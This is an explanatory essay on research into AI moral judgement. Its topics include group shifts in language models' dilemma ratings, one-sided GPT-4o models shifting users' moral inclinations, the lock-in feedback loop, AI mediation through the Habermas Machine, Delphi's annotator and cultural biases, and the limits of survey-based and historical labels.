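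The models shifted in the same direction as the Munich groups. For dilemmas in which someone harms another person directly, such as by pushing him, the estimated effect of working in a group was 0.594 on the log-odds scale, which multiplies the odds of a rating above any given point by about 1.8. If a model working alone gave a rating above 4 half the time, it would do so about 64% of the time in a group. Ratings did not change significantly for dilemmas in which the harm is indirect, such as by flipping a switch. All six models shifted, though GPT-4.1 did so reliably only in groups of three.

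It is less clear whether the models shifted for the same reasons as people. Keshmirian and colleagues conclude that they did not, and that the reasons differ from model to model. GPT-4.1 became more willing to break a norm, but only when doing so had the best consequences. Llama 3.3 in groups also became more favourable to some decisions with the worst consequences, which utilitarianism would not recommend. Features of arguments that are linked to utilitarian judgement in people, such as how emotional or abstract the arguments are, did not explain the models' shift.

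For now, the finding that models shift is much firmer than any explanation of why. Across all the models, the only significant shift on the four-version dilemmas came in the version where the action had the best consequences and also respected the norm. Keshmirian and colleagues interpret this as greater sensitivity to consequences, but a model that gave more weight to norms, or favoured action more in general, would shift the same way in that version. They also report that groups became more impartial between people, but their model-by-model estimates, read as labelled, show impartiality falling significantly in three models and rising significantly in none. The sign convention may have changed between the two analyses.

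Helen, Paul and Anna know different things and have different things to lose, whereas copies of a model start with the same knowledge and much the same opinions, so a conversation between copies adds text but no independent point of view. The main comparison does not separate the effect of having a partner from the effect of six more rounds of writing. Keshmirian and colleagues suggest giving the copies different starting positions, which would imitate a human group more faithfully.

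A simulation of this kind would have correctly predicted the direction of human discussion in Munich but not in *Fickle Judgments*, so it would be risky to use one in place of asking people.

### What a one-sided model does to the people who use it

People mostly use these models on their own. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model with a fixed moral outlook changes users' moral outlooks. They set up two versions of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, one to argue from deontological principles and the other from utilitarian ones. They preregistered their hypotheses and analyses in October 2024.

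In their first study 124 people answered 20 moral dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed each dilemma with one of the two models before judging it again, and two weeks after that they answered the same dilemmas alone. In ten of the dilemmas a harmful act does more good than harm, and in the other ten it does not. If Rᵢ is the share of the first ten in which a person rejects the harmful act, and R꜀ is the share of the second ten, her utilitarian and deontological inclinations are

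U = R꜀ − Rᵢ and D = Rᵢ / (1 − U)

Someone who rejects the harmful act in five of the first ten and nine of the second ten has U = 0.4 and D ≈ 0.83. If a conversation leads her to accept the harmful act in two more of the first ten, U rises to 0.6 while D falls only to 0.75. The method can therefore distinguish a stronger concern for outcomes from a weaker attachment to rules, which a count of utilitarian answers cannot do. D can't be calculated for anyone whose answers are entirely utilitarian, because the formula would divide by zero. Lyu and colleagues excluded five such people across their two studies.

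The published averages appear to be standardised, so one point is roughly one standard deviation:

| Model's principles | Inclination measured | Before | After the discussion | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deontological | Deontological | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Utilitarian | Utilitarian | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

These are large changes from about two and a half exchanges per dilemma. About 72% of the deontological shift and 81% of the utilitarian shift remained after two weeks. In each group, the other inclination did not change significantly. The study had no group that answered the dilemmas three times without a model, but repetition alone would not move two randomly assigned groups in different directions.

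Lyu and colleagues infer that people had internalised the arguments. That may be right, but participants saw the same 20 dilemmas every time, and some may just have remembered what they decided. A change of principle should also show up in their answers to new dilemmas.

In their second study, 274 Americans did answer new questions, though immediately after the conversations. Compared with a control group that answered the dilemmas without a model, people who talked to the deontological model had stronger deontological inclinations (by 0.77 standard deviations) and weaker utilitarian ones (by 0.75). The utilitarian model raised utilitarian inclinations by 0.67. Everyone then rated 11 proposed policies on seven-point scales. According to a statistical analysis of how the models might have affected these ratings, stronger deontological inclinations reduced support for ten of the policies and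 willingness to vote for all 11. The largest reduction in support, about half a point, was for a policy of free choice on abortion. The utilitarian model had no significant effect of this kind on any policy.

The policies ranged from abortion rights and legal euthanasia to the death penalty and the torture of terrorists. Few political outlooks oppose all of these. Lyu and colleagues suggest that people who become warier of doing wrong prefer to leave existing policy alone. Their analysis, however, estimates only the part of the effect that passes through deontological inclinations, not the overall difference in support between people who talked to the model and people who did not. It also assumes that nothing else explains the link between those inclinations and policy opinions. The random assignment is therefore good evidence that talking to the model changed moral inclinations, but weaker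 evidence that it changed political opinions.

These participants were arguably deliberating, because they heard arguments, replied to them and made their own final judgement. A friend who always argued from duty might have had a similar effect, but a friend talks to only a few people, who also hear from other friends. A widely used model with one moral outlook could give millions of people the same side of the argument and shift their judgements in the same direction. Lyu and colleagues built their models to be one-sided, so the experiments can't show how far an ordinary assistant, which usually mentions several considerations, would have this effect.

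### How a model can learn opinions it helped to form

If models change what people think, they also change the data from which developers train later models. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) describes the resulting loop, which for moral judgements would work like this:

1. People record moral judgements, and developers train a model on them.
2. Other people consult the model, and some of them adopt its answer.
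3. Their later judgements, as paid labels or ordinary writing online, carry the model's influence.
4. Developers train the next model on those judgements, and people consult it in turn.

The paper's hypothesis is that this loop entrenches existing views, reduces their diversity and may eventually fix a population on false beliefs.

An invented example shows how a minority could get stuck. In a town where 40% of people think it's okay to move a parent into a care home, a model returns the majority verdict, "it's wrong". Each year a share a of the people who say "okay" defer to the model, while a share b of the people who say "wrong" change their minds after arguing with a neighbour. If xₜ is the share who say "okay" in year t, then

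xₜ₊₁ = (1 − a)xₜ + b(1 − xₜ)

for as long as the majority stays where it is. Without the model, a is zero, and if argument persuades 10% of the others each year, the minority grows from 40% to 46% and then to 51%, so within two years the majority has changed sides. Now suppose that 20% of the minority defer to the model each year. Their share falls to 38% and then to 37%, and it settles at b/(a + b), which is one third. People in the town argue exactly as persuasively as before, but the majority never changes. Fresh labels every year make no difference, because the model is already accurate about a town that it has helped to hold in place.

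The loop can also favour the new view. If argument persuades 20% a year and only 10% defer, the minority still passes half in two years, and the model then switches its verdict and reinforces the new majority. The outcome depends on how much people defer compared with how much they persuade one another, and on what the model tells them. There is a practical argument for reporting the split, because someone who learns that 40% of her neighbours agree with her has less reason to think she is mistaken than someone who reads "it's wrong".

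In Lyu and colleagues' experiments, people who talked to a model adopted some of its outlook and kept it for at least two weeks, which is evidence for the second step. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* adds a formal model of the whole loop and claims to provide the first real-world evidence that the loop reinforces users' beliefs. But reinforcing beliefs is far from making a population converge on a false one. The paper leaves open how lock-in would interact with forces that push people and models to explore new ideas, and those forces could be strong in a society where people keep arguing.

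### Mediating instead of judging

A model can also mediate a discussion without giving a verdict. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues built one such system, the Habermas Machine, in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). Each member of a group writes an opinion on a social or political question. The system drafts a statement that it predicts the whole group could endorse, the members criticise the draft, and the system revises it.

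For Helen's family, a moral judgement model would answer "it's okay" or "it's wrong". A mediator would use what Paul, Anna and Helen each wrote and might draft a statement such as "We agree that Dad can't be alone at night, and that Anna and Helen have carried most of the work so far." Paul could object that the draft leaves out the promise. The three of them would still decide whether to move their father.

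The experiments involved 5,734 participants. According to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*, people preferred the AI system's statements to those of human mediators in 56% of cases. Afterwards, participants often changed their views and moved closer to agreement. The results also held in a demographically representative citizens' assembly.

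The Habermas Machine brought people's views closer together than an exchange of written opinions did, but we don't know whether it would do better than a good conversation. The Harvard summary says that unmediated discussions did not reduce disagreement, but the original article describes the comparison as "simply sharing opinions with others". Reading other people's opinions involves much less than arguing with them. The groups in Buenos Aires discussed issues without a mediator, and in the groups that reached agreement, members' views moved closer together.

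The system's treatment of minority views is also disputed. Tessler and colleagues say that it gave dissenting voices a prominent place in its statements instead of simply appealing to the majority. According to the Harvard summary, it included the minority position about as much as human mediators did, and presented the majority position better than they did. Both accounts can be true, in which case the system would give Paul a fair hearing in Helen's family, though no better than a competent human mediator would.

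The Habermas Machine is also a model trained on labels. Tessler and colleagues used people's ratings of earlier statements to train it to maximise the group's approval. Those people rated contributions to a discussion rather than acts, and users could reject the result and say why. The system therefore gives users a chance to object, which Talat and colleagues find missing from moral judgement models. This suggests that training on labels may be less of an obstacle to useful deliberation than treating a model's output as a verdict.

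Approval is still an imperfect target. People may approve a vague statement more readily than an honest one, and the people in Munich approved ratings that they did not privately share. Tessler and colleagues partly guard against this by also measuring people's own views afterwards. A mediator also has power over which remarks count as common ground, and people may notice an omission less readily than a verdict they dislike.

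Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* accepts the statistics but argues that AI should strengthen the human relationships that define democratic participation. This objection has some force even when the mediator is fair. Paul's offer to pay for a night carer came out of his quarrel with Anna. If they had each written to a machine instead, it might have softened her words and so removed his reason for making the offer. Much less would be lost among large groups of strangers, who were never going to talk to one another at length.

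The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation* notes that little research has measured whether language models help with deliberation. A useful next experiment would give some groups a verdict, some a mediator and some only time to talk, and record how long they kept talking, what new options they came up with, and what each person thought a month later.

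## Whether labels hold across cultures and over time

The opposite results in Munich and in *Fickle Judgments* suggest that where people live affects how they deliberate as well as what they conclude. A developer can still treat this as a sampling problem. If Delphi's labels come from Americans, the remedy is to also pay annotators in Hanoi, Lagos and Lima, and let the model answer differently for each place.

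Critics can reply that a culture is partly a continuing argument over what its shared norms mean. If so, a table with one verdict per country misrepresents the culture, however carefully researchers counted. Helen, Paul and Anna all believe in filial duty but disagree about what it requires. An entry such as "80% agree that children should care for ageing parents" could count all three among the 80% without recording their disagreement.

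### Who labelled Delphi's data

Jiang and colleagues had no direct access to the annotators behind the Norm Bank, so they relied on what the source datasets' papers said about them. According to Fraser and colleagues, nothing is known about the annotators of two of the datasets that went into Delphi except that they worked on Mechanical Turk. The annotators that papers do describe resemble American Mechanical Turk workers in general, who are younger, poorer, better educated and more often white than other Americans, and who lean towards the Democrats.

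Delphi makes some correct distinctions between countries. It returns "normal" for greeting someone with a kiss on the cheek in France and "rude" for doing so in Vietnam. American annotators are unlikely to have labelled many Vietnamese greetings, so this distinction probably comes from the text used to pretrain Delphi's base model, T5. But Delphi also returns "it is normal" for eating with the left hand in India or Sri Lanka, where many people consider this unclean and offensive. Jiang and colleagues conclude that Delphi's cultural awareness is not systematic, and they call for data from people around the world.

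The sources cited for the correct answers are a website for expatriates and an online etiquette guide. Such guides help visitors avoid giving offence, and Delphi's answer would have misled a tourist at a wedding in Colombo. But they do not record what a left-handed girl in Chennai says to her grandmother about the rule, or what her grandmother allows at home. More labels from India would correct Delphi's verdict, but they would include the girl's view only if researchers asked for it.

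### What Delphi has in common with its annotators

Two of the three questionnaires that Fraser and colleagues adapted for Delphi add to the comparison between Delphi and young, liberal Westerners. One is based on the anthropologist Richard Shweder, who argued after spending time in India that people's morality can rest on community (interdependence and hierarchy) and divinity (purity and cleanliness) as well as autonomy (personal rights and freedoms). Delphi can only agree, disagree or stay neutral, so Fraser and colleagues wrote ten prompts for each statement and added up the answers. Delphi scored highest on autonomy, then divinity, then community. Americans, especially younger ones, also score highest on autonomy.

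The other questionnaire measures two parts of utilitarianism. Delphi agreed with every item on treating all people's welfare as equally important, and with none on harming someone for the greater good. In earlier research, Democrats were more likely than Republicans to endorse the first idea and less likely to endorse the second.

Delphi's verdicts on particular cases fit this profile less well. Fraser and colleagues tried five stories such as one in which a family cooks and eats its dog after a car has killed it. Research in the United States and Brazil had found that people whose ethics centre on autonomy and harm seldom condemn such acts, because nobody gets hurt. Delphi condemned all five. It also condemned 11 of 16 breaches of mere convention, including a man putting ketchup on a Caesar salad, which human respondents had rated as strange but not immoral.

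The questionnaires therefore support only the claim that Delphi's answers on abstract statements resemble those of the groups that supplied most of its labels. The resemblance does not reliably extend to its judgements of cases. The evidence is also indirect, because Fraser and colleagues compared Delphi with published group averages, and none of its annotators filled in the questionnaires.

### Agreement with people in other countries

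A more direct test is to ask people elsewhere to label the same descriptions. Santy, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *NLPositionality*, did this with volunteers on a website that shows participants how their answers compare with other people's. For the part of the study about social acceptability, 612 people judged 300 descriptions from Social Chemistry, the Norm Bank's largest source. The researchers chose descriptions on which people were likely to disagree. They then correlated each group's average ratings with the original labels and with the answers of Delphi and GPT-4. A correlation of 1 would mean that a group's ratings rise and fall exactly in step with the labels, and 0 would mean no relationship. These are some of the results, by the region where participants had lived longest:

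| Region | Ratings | Original labels | Delphi | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English-speaking | 8,289 | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| Confucian | 528 | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| West and South Asia | 413 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| African-Islamic | 316 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| Latin American | 281 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.47 |
| Baltic | 140 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.71 |

Santy and colleagues conclude that the dataset and the models agree most with young, white, educated people from English-speaking countries. They note that the pattern is weaker for Delphi.

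The table overstates the differences between regions, because the groups differ so much in size. English speakers supplied about 28 ratings per description, while the African-Islamic and Latin American groups supplied about one. An average of 28 ratings is much steadier than a single person's, and unsteady ratings lower a correlation. If ρ is the typical agreement between two raters, the average of n ratings has a reliability of

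nρ / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

and the correlation shrinks with the square root of this figure. Agreement among the English-speaking participants was 0.51. With one rating per description instead of 28, their correlation with the original labels would therefore drop from 0.76 to about 0.55, which is almost exactly the African-Islamic figure. Their correlation with Delphi would drop from 0.61 to about 0.44. The other regions' correlations with Delphi range from 0.41 to 0.72, so there is little sign here that Delphi agrees less with them.

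The comparison by native language uses larger groups. The original labels correlate at 0.76 with native English speakers' ratings and at 0.62 with non-native speakers' ratings. A similar correction reduces this gap from 0.14 to about 0.09, so the labels probably fit native speakers better, but by less than the published gap.

People in the same country also disagree. On average, women rated "telling a woman what to do" as "it's bad", while men rated it as "it's okay". A developer who collected labels from every country but averaged them within each would lose this disagreement, just as a majority vote loses Paul's.

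### Forty million forced choices

The largest collection of moral choices from around the world is the 39.6 million decisions that Awad and colleagues gathered from players of the Moral Machine, the online game about unavoidable crashes. They compared players' preferences by country and found three broad clusters of countries, which they called Western, Eastern and Southern. This is good evidence that labels from one part of the world can misrepresent another. A carmaker could in principle give its cars different settings for each cluster.

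Critics object that the game's format shaped the answers. Players had to choose between two outcomes, and could not say that a car should take no account of who the pedestrians are. The following invented example shows how much this could matter. In each of two countries, 100 players decide whether a car should hit a child or a pensioner:

| | Spare the child | Spare the pensioner | Ignore age |
|---|---|---|---|
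| Country A, forced choice | 80 | 20 | not offered |
| Country B, forced choice | 60 | 40 | not offered |
| Either country, free choice | 20 | 10 | 70 |

The two countries seem to value youth differently when players are forced to choose, but their answers are identical when players can choose freely. Most people in both countries then reject the comparison that the game asks them to make. The difference comes from how the 70 people who would ignore age chose when they were forced to.

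The country clusters alone cannot show that people in each one would endorse the policy their choices imply. The clusters may reflect something deeper than tie-breaking, since preferences that varied at random would be unlikely to group countries so neatly. But the way people break ties could also be cultural, and collecting another 40 million decisions in the same format would not help tell these explanations apart.

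### What newer models know about national averages

General language models are trained on text from many countries, so they might capture moral differences that Delphi's annotators did not know about. *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (Mohammadi, Papadopoulou et al., 2025) compared about 20 models with two international surveys. Between 2017 and 2020, the World Values Survey asked people in 55 countries how justifiable they found 19 things, such as divorce and cheating on taxes. The Pew Research Center's 2013 survey covered eight moral topics in 39 countries.

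For most models, the researchers completed a sentence such as "People in Vietnam believe divorce is ..." in two opposite ways and measured

Δ = log p(approving sentence) − log p(disapproving sentence)

Δ rises with the probability the model assigns to the approving sentence. The researchers averaged Δ over five pairs of opposites, including "ethical" and "unethical", and correlated the results with the survey averages. They could not get these probabilities from OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, so they asked those models for a number between −1 and 1.

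Mohammadi and colleagues found that many older or smaller models had correlations near or below zero, while the GPT-4o models and some other recent ones did substantially better. Google's Gemma 2, with 9 billion parameters, reached 0.44 on the World Values Survey and 0.57 on Pew. But Llama 3.3, a more recent model with 70 billion parameters, scored close to zero on both, below the smallest version of GPT-2 from 2019. Llama 2 scored −0.60 on Pew. It is unlikely to have learned the opposite of people's moral opinions, so this method probably measures, in part, how a model handles particular wordings.

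The surveys are also an awkward standard because averaging the answers hides what people meant. Mohammadi and colleagues scored each Pew answer as 1 for "morally acceptable", −1 for "morally unacceptable" and 0 for "not a moral issue". A country therefore averages 0 on drinking alcohol if everybody says it is not a moral issue, or if half the population approves of it and half condemns it. For the World Values Survey, whose scale runs from 1 ("never justifiable") to 10, they replaced missing answers with 0. If those zeros went into the averages, as their description suggests, declining to answer counted as stronger condemnation than answering "never justifiable". In a country where 20% of people decline to answer and the rest average 5, the recorded average would be 4.

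A high correlation might not show knowledge of cultural differences anyway. The main correlations appear to pool all countries and topics, and topics differ a great deal. Consider an invented case with two of each:

| | Divorce | Political violence |
|---|---|---|
| Survey, country A | 0.4 | −0.6 |
| Survey, country B | 0.0 | −0.8 |
| Model, either country | 0.2 | −0.7 |

This model gives the same answers for both countries, yet its correlation with the survey is 0.94, because it has learned that people everywhere condemn political violence more than divorce. Mohammadi and colleagues use further tests to detect this problem, including whether a model groups countries as the surveys do. *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (2025) compares how much moral judgements vary between countries in the models and in the surveys, which would also detect such a model. *EvalMORAAL*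 (2025) uses the same two surveys, but has models reason step by step and uses a language model as judge.

Better methods and newer models will probably bring the estimates closer to the surveys. That would be useful to someone who wants to know what most Indonesians think of divorce, but it would not show that a model captures how Indonesians argue about it, because the surveys did not cover their reasoning.

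### Who may interpret a rule

Much of morality may be the same across cultures. Jiang and colleagues cite research in law, anthropology and psychology that finds important similarities in people's moral systems, including prohibitions of homicide across legal systems. They see some reason for optimism about teaching AI systems these shared norms. A label for "killing a stranger for fun" should transfer well between cultures. But people who agree that murder is wrong can still disagree about whether euthanasia, abortion or a drone strike is murder, and labelling murder as wrong doesn't resolve that disagreement.

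In an example from Talat and colleagues, Delphi returned "you shouldn't" both for "drinking coffee if you're Mormon" and for drinking coffee when pregnant. They use the pair to argue that Delphi's data mixes religious rules with medical advice. The identical labels also leave out a difference in who is entitled to say what the rule means. A doctor who has never been pregnant can explain the risks of caffeine, and new evidence could change her advice to everyone. An annotator with no connection to the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints can report that Mormons avoid coffee, but she has no standing to decide what the prohibition covers.

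Mormon scripture advises against "hot drinks", which church leaders have long taken to mean coffee and tea. Members have had to interpret whether the rule covers iced coffee, decaffeinated coffee and cola. Talat and colleagues describe it as a historical prohibition of caffeine, which is one interpretation and would also rule out cola. A Mormon student who drinks cola may think she is keeping the rule, while her roommate thinks she is exploiting a loophole. They can appeal to the rule's wording, its purpose, or what a church leader has said, and these do not all carry the same authority. Someone who has left the Church may know all these arguments and no longer feel bound by them.

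The label "You shouldn't" is the same whether it comes from a church leader, the roommate, the former member or an American annotator who once read about Mormons. Talat and colleagues quote Ananny's remark that ethical inquiry is not "a test to be passed or a culture to be interrogated". A survey interrogates a culture in this sense, because it collects answers to questions the researchers chose and weights every answer equally, even where the people concerned think some of them have more authority than others.

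A defender of labels can argue that a simple answer is often enough. A host deciding what to serve a Mormon guest should know that many Mormons avoid coffee, but doesn't need to join the argument about cola. Researchers could also record each annotator's relationship to the group and reasons for the answer. Shweder's work gives this reply some support. He learned about community and divinity by spending time listening to people in India, and other researchers later turned his findings into a 44-item questionnaire. The questionnaire lets people compare cultures, but it would not exist without that earlier work.

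General language models could also describe the disagreement about cola instead of giving a verdict as Delphi does, because they were probably trained on sermons, forum arguments and former members' memoirs. Researchers could test a model's description by showing it to people on each side and asking whether they recognise their own view, what the description leaves out, and whose interpretation it treats as official. The results would be harder to summarise than a correlation, and the participants might disagree about the description too.

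### How quickly labels go out of date

The Pew survey was already 12 years old when Mohammadi and colleagues used it to score models. If opinion had changed since then, a model would have scored lower for accurately reflecting current opinion.

How much this matters depends on the norm. Few people have changed their minds about whether one should help a friend, but attitudes to same-sex relationships have changed greatly in many countries within a lifetime. Suppose that in one country 35% of people accept such relationships when researchers collect their labels, 50% do so ten years later, and 65% after twenty. These figures are invented, but they make it possible to work out what happens to a model that keeps predicting 35%:

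| Years since labelling | Actual acceptance | Error | Extra loss per label | People who share the old majority verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35% | 0 points | 0 nats | 65% |
| 10 | 50% | 15 points | 0.05 nats | 50% |
| 20 | 65% | 30 points | 0.19 nats | 35% |

Between the tenth and twentieth years, the error in percentage points doubles and the extra loss roughly quadruples. At first, about two-thirds of the population agree with a model trained on the majority verdict, but later about two-thirds disagree with it.

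New labels from a fresh sample of annotators would show that moral views had changed, but not whether people had changed their minds or been replaced by a younger generation. Suppose acceptance of same-sex relationships rises by 15 percentage points over ten years, while 15% of adults die and young adults take their place. If 20% of those who died accepted same-sex relationships and 80% of the newcomers do, replacement accounts for 0.15 × (80 − 20) = 9 points. The other 6 points must come from people who changed their minds. The same rise could also come entirely from persuasion or entirely from replacement, and the labels would look the same. Researchers can tell these cases apart only if they follow the same people over time.

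### Learning from nine centuries of text

If moral change follows patterns, a model might learn them from a longer record. In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) collected 38 gigabytes of text written between 1221 and 2022, including books, newspapers and legal documents. They trained a small and a large version of Meta's Llama 3 on each century's text, producing 18 models that stand in for people of the 13th to the 21st centuries. They described each model's values with 19 numbers, based on its answers to questions about moral choices and world views.

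Qiu and colleagues use these models to set three tasks for methods of training an AI system. The first is to track people's values as they change over the centuries, and the second is to predict later values from earlier ones. In the third, the AI system's answers also influence the simulated people, and the method scores well if their values end up close to those of later centuries. This third task simulates the feedback loop described in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*.

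Qiu and colleagues compared methods that retrain the model on each century's preferences with methods that extrapolate the trend and train the model on the forecast. Forecasting was not clearly better. On the prediction task, a method that only follows current values scored highest, at 31.7, and the best forecasting method scored 31.3. With a different training technique, forecasting scored higher, by 29.5 to 23.3. Straight-line forecasts usually did worse than either following current values or forecasting with a more flexible curve. The researchers call these results exploratory and far from conclusive.

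The historical stand-ins are also doubtful. Llama 3 was trained on an enormous amount of modern text before any from the 13th century, so the "medieval" model may reflect later views of slavery and heresy. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that the models reflect historical trends in values only to a limited extent, and that the texts lack cultural diversity. More than 99.9% of the documents are in English. The record also overrepresents people who could write and whose words somebody chose to keep, so it includes far more from slave owners than from the people they enslaved.

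Even with perfect stand-ins, the method's definition of progress would be a problem. Qiu and colleagues measure progress by closeness to the values of later centuries, to avoid choosing a direction for morality themselves. If a society abolished torture and brought it back a hundred years later, a system that predicted the return would score higher on progress. Avoiding this would require a standard for telling improvement from mere change, which dates on documents cannot provide. The moral graph's arrows at least record that people thought one value was wiser than another.

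### Does regular relabelling solve the problem?

Developers may not need to forecast changes in opinion if they can collect new labels often enough. In the invented country, acceptance rises by 1.5 points a year, so two-year-old labels are off by 3 points. A sample of 100 annotators has a standard error of about 5 points, so the labels' age would matter less than chance differences in who took part. Regular relabelling is a good solution for a model that only has to report what people think. It would also work across countries, given enough money and willing annotators.

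Relabelling does less to support the claim that a model captures moral change. Qiu and colleagues say that merely following people's values "still tends to reinforce the status quo", and relabelling is a way of following. When acceptance stands at 35%, the model outputs 35%. It outputs 50% only after parents, priests, novelists and campaigners have raised acceptance to that level. Following opinion in this way would not be a fault if the model had no effect on opinion, but people's deference to a model can hold opinion in place, as it did in the invented town that was divided over care homes.

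Relabelling is also limited because it collects a new judgement j on an old description s, and some moral changes begin when people find a new way to describe what is happening. Before the phrase "sexual harassment" came into use in the 1970s, a dataset might have contained "a manager flirting with his secretary". Annotators could have relabelled that description every year, and some would have changed their verdicts, but it would still have presented the manager's conduct as flirtation. Women supplied the new description by comparing their experiences at work and arguing about what to call them, and only then could anyone have asked annotators to judge it.

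A developer can add new descriptions as they appear, just as the Delphi team added queries from the public, but someone has to think of them first, as Anna did with her question about daughters and front rooms. Annotators could judge "moving my father into a care home" every year for twenty years without being asked about daughters, unless someone like Anna had persuaded a researcher that the question was worth asking.
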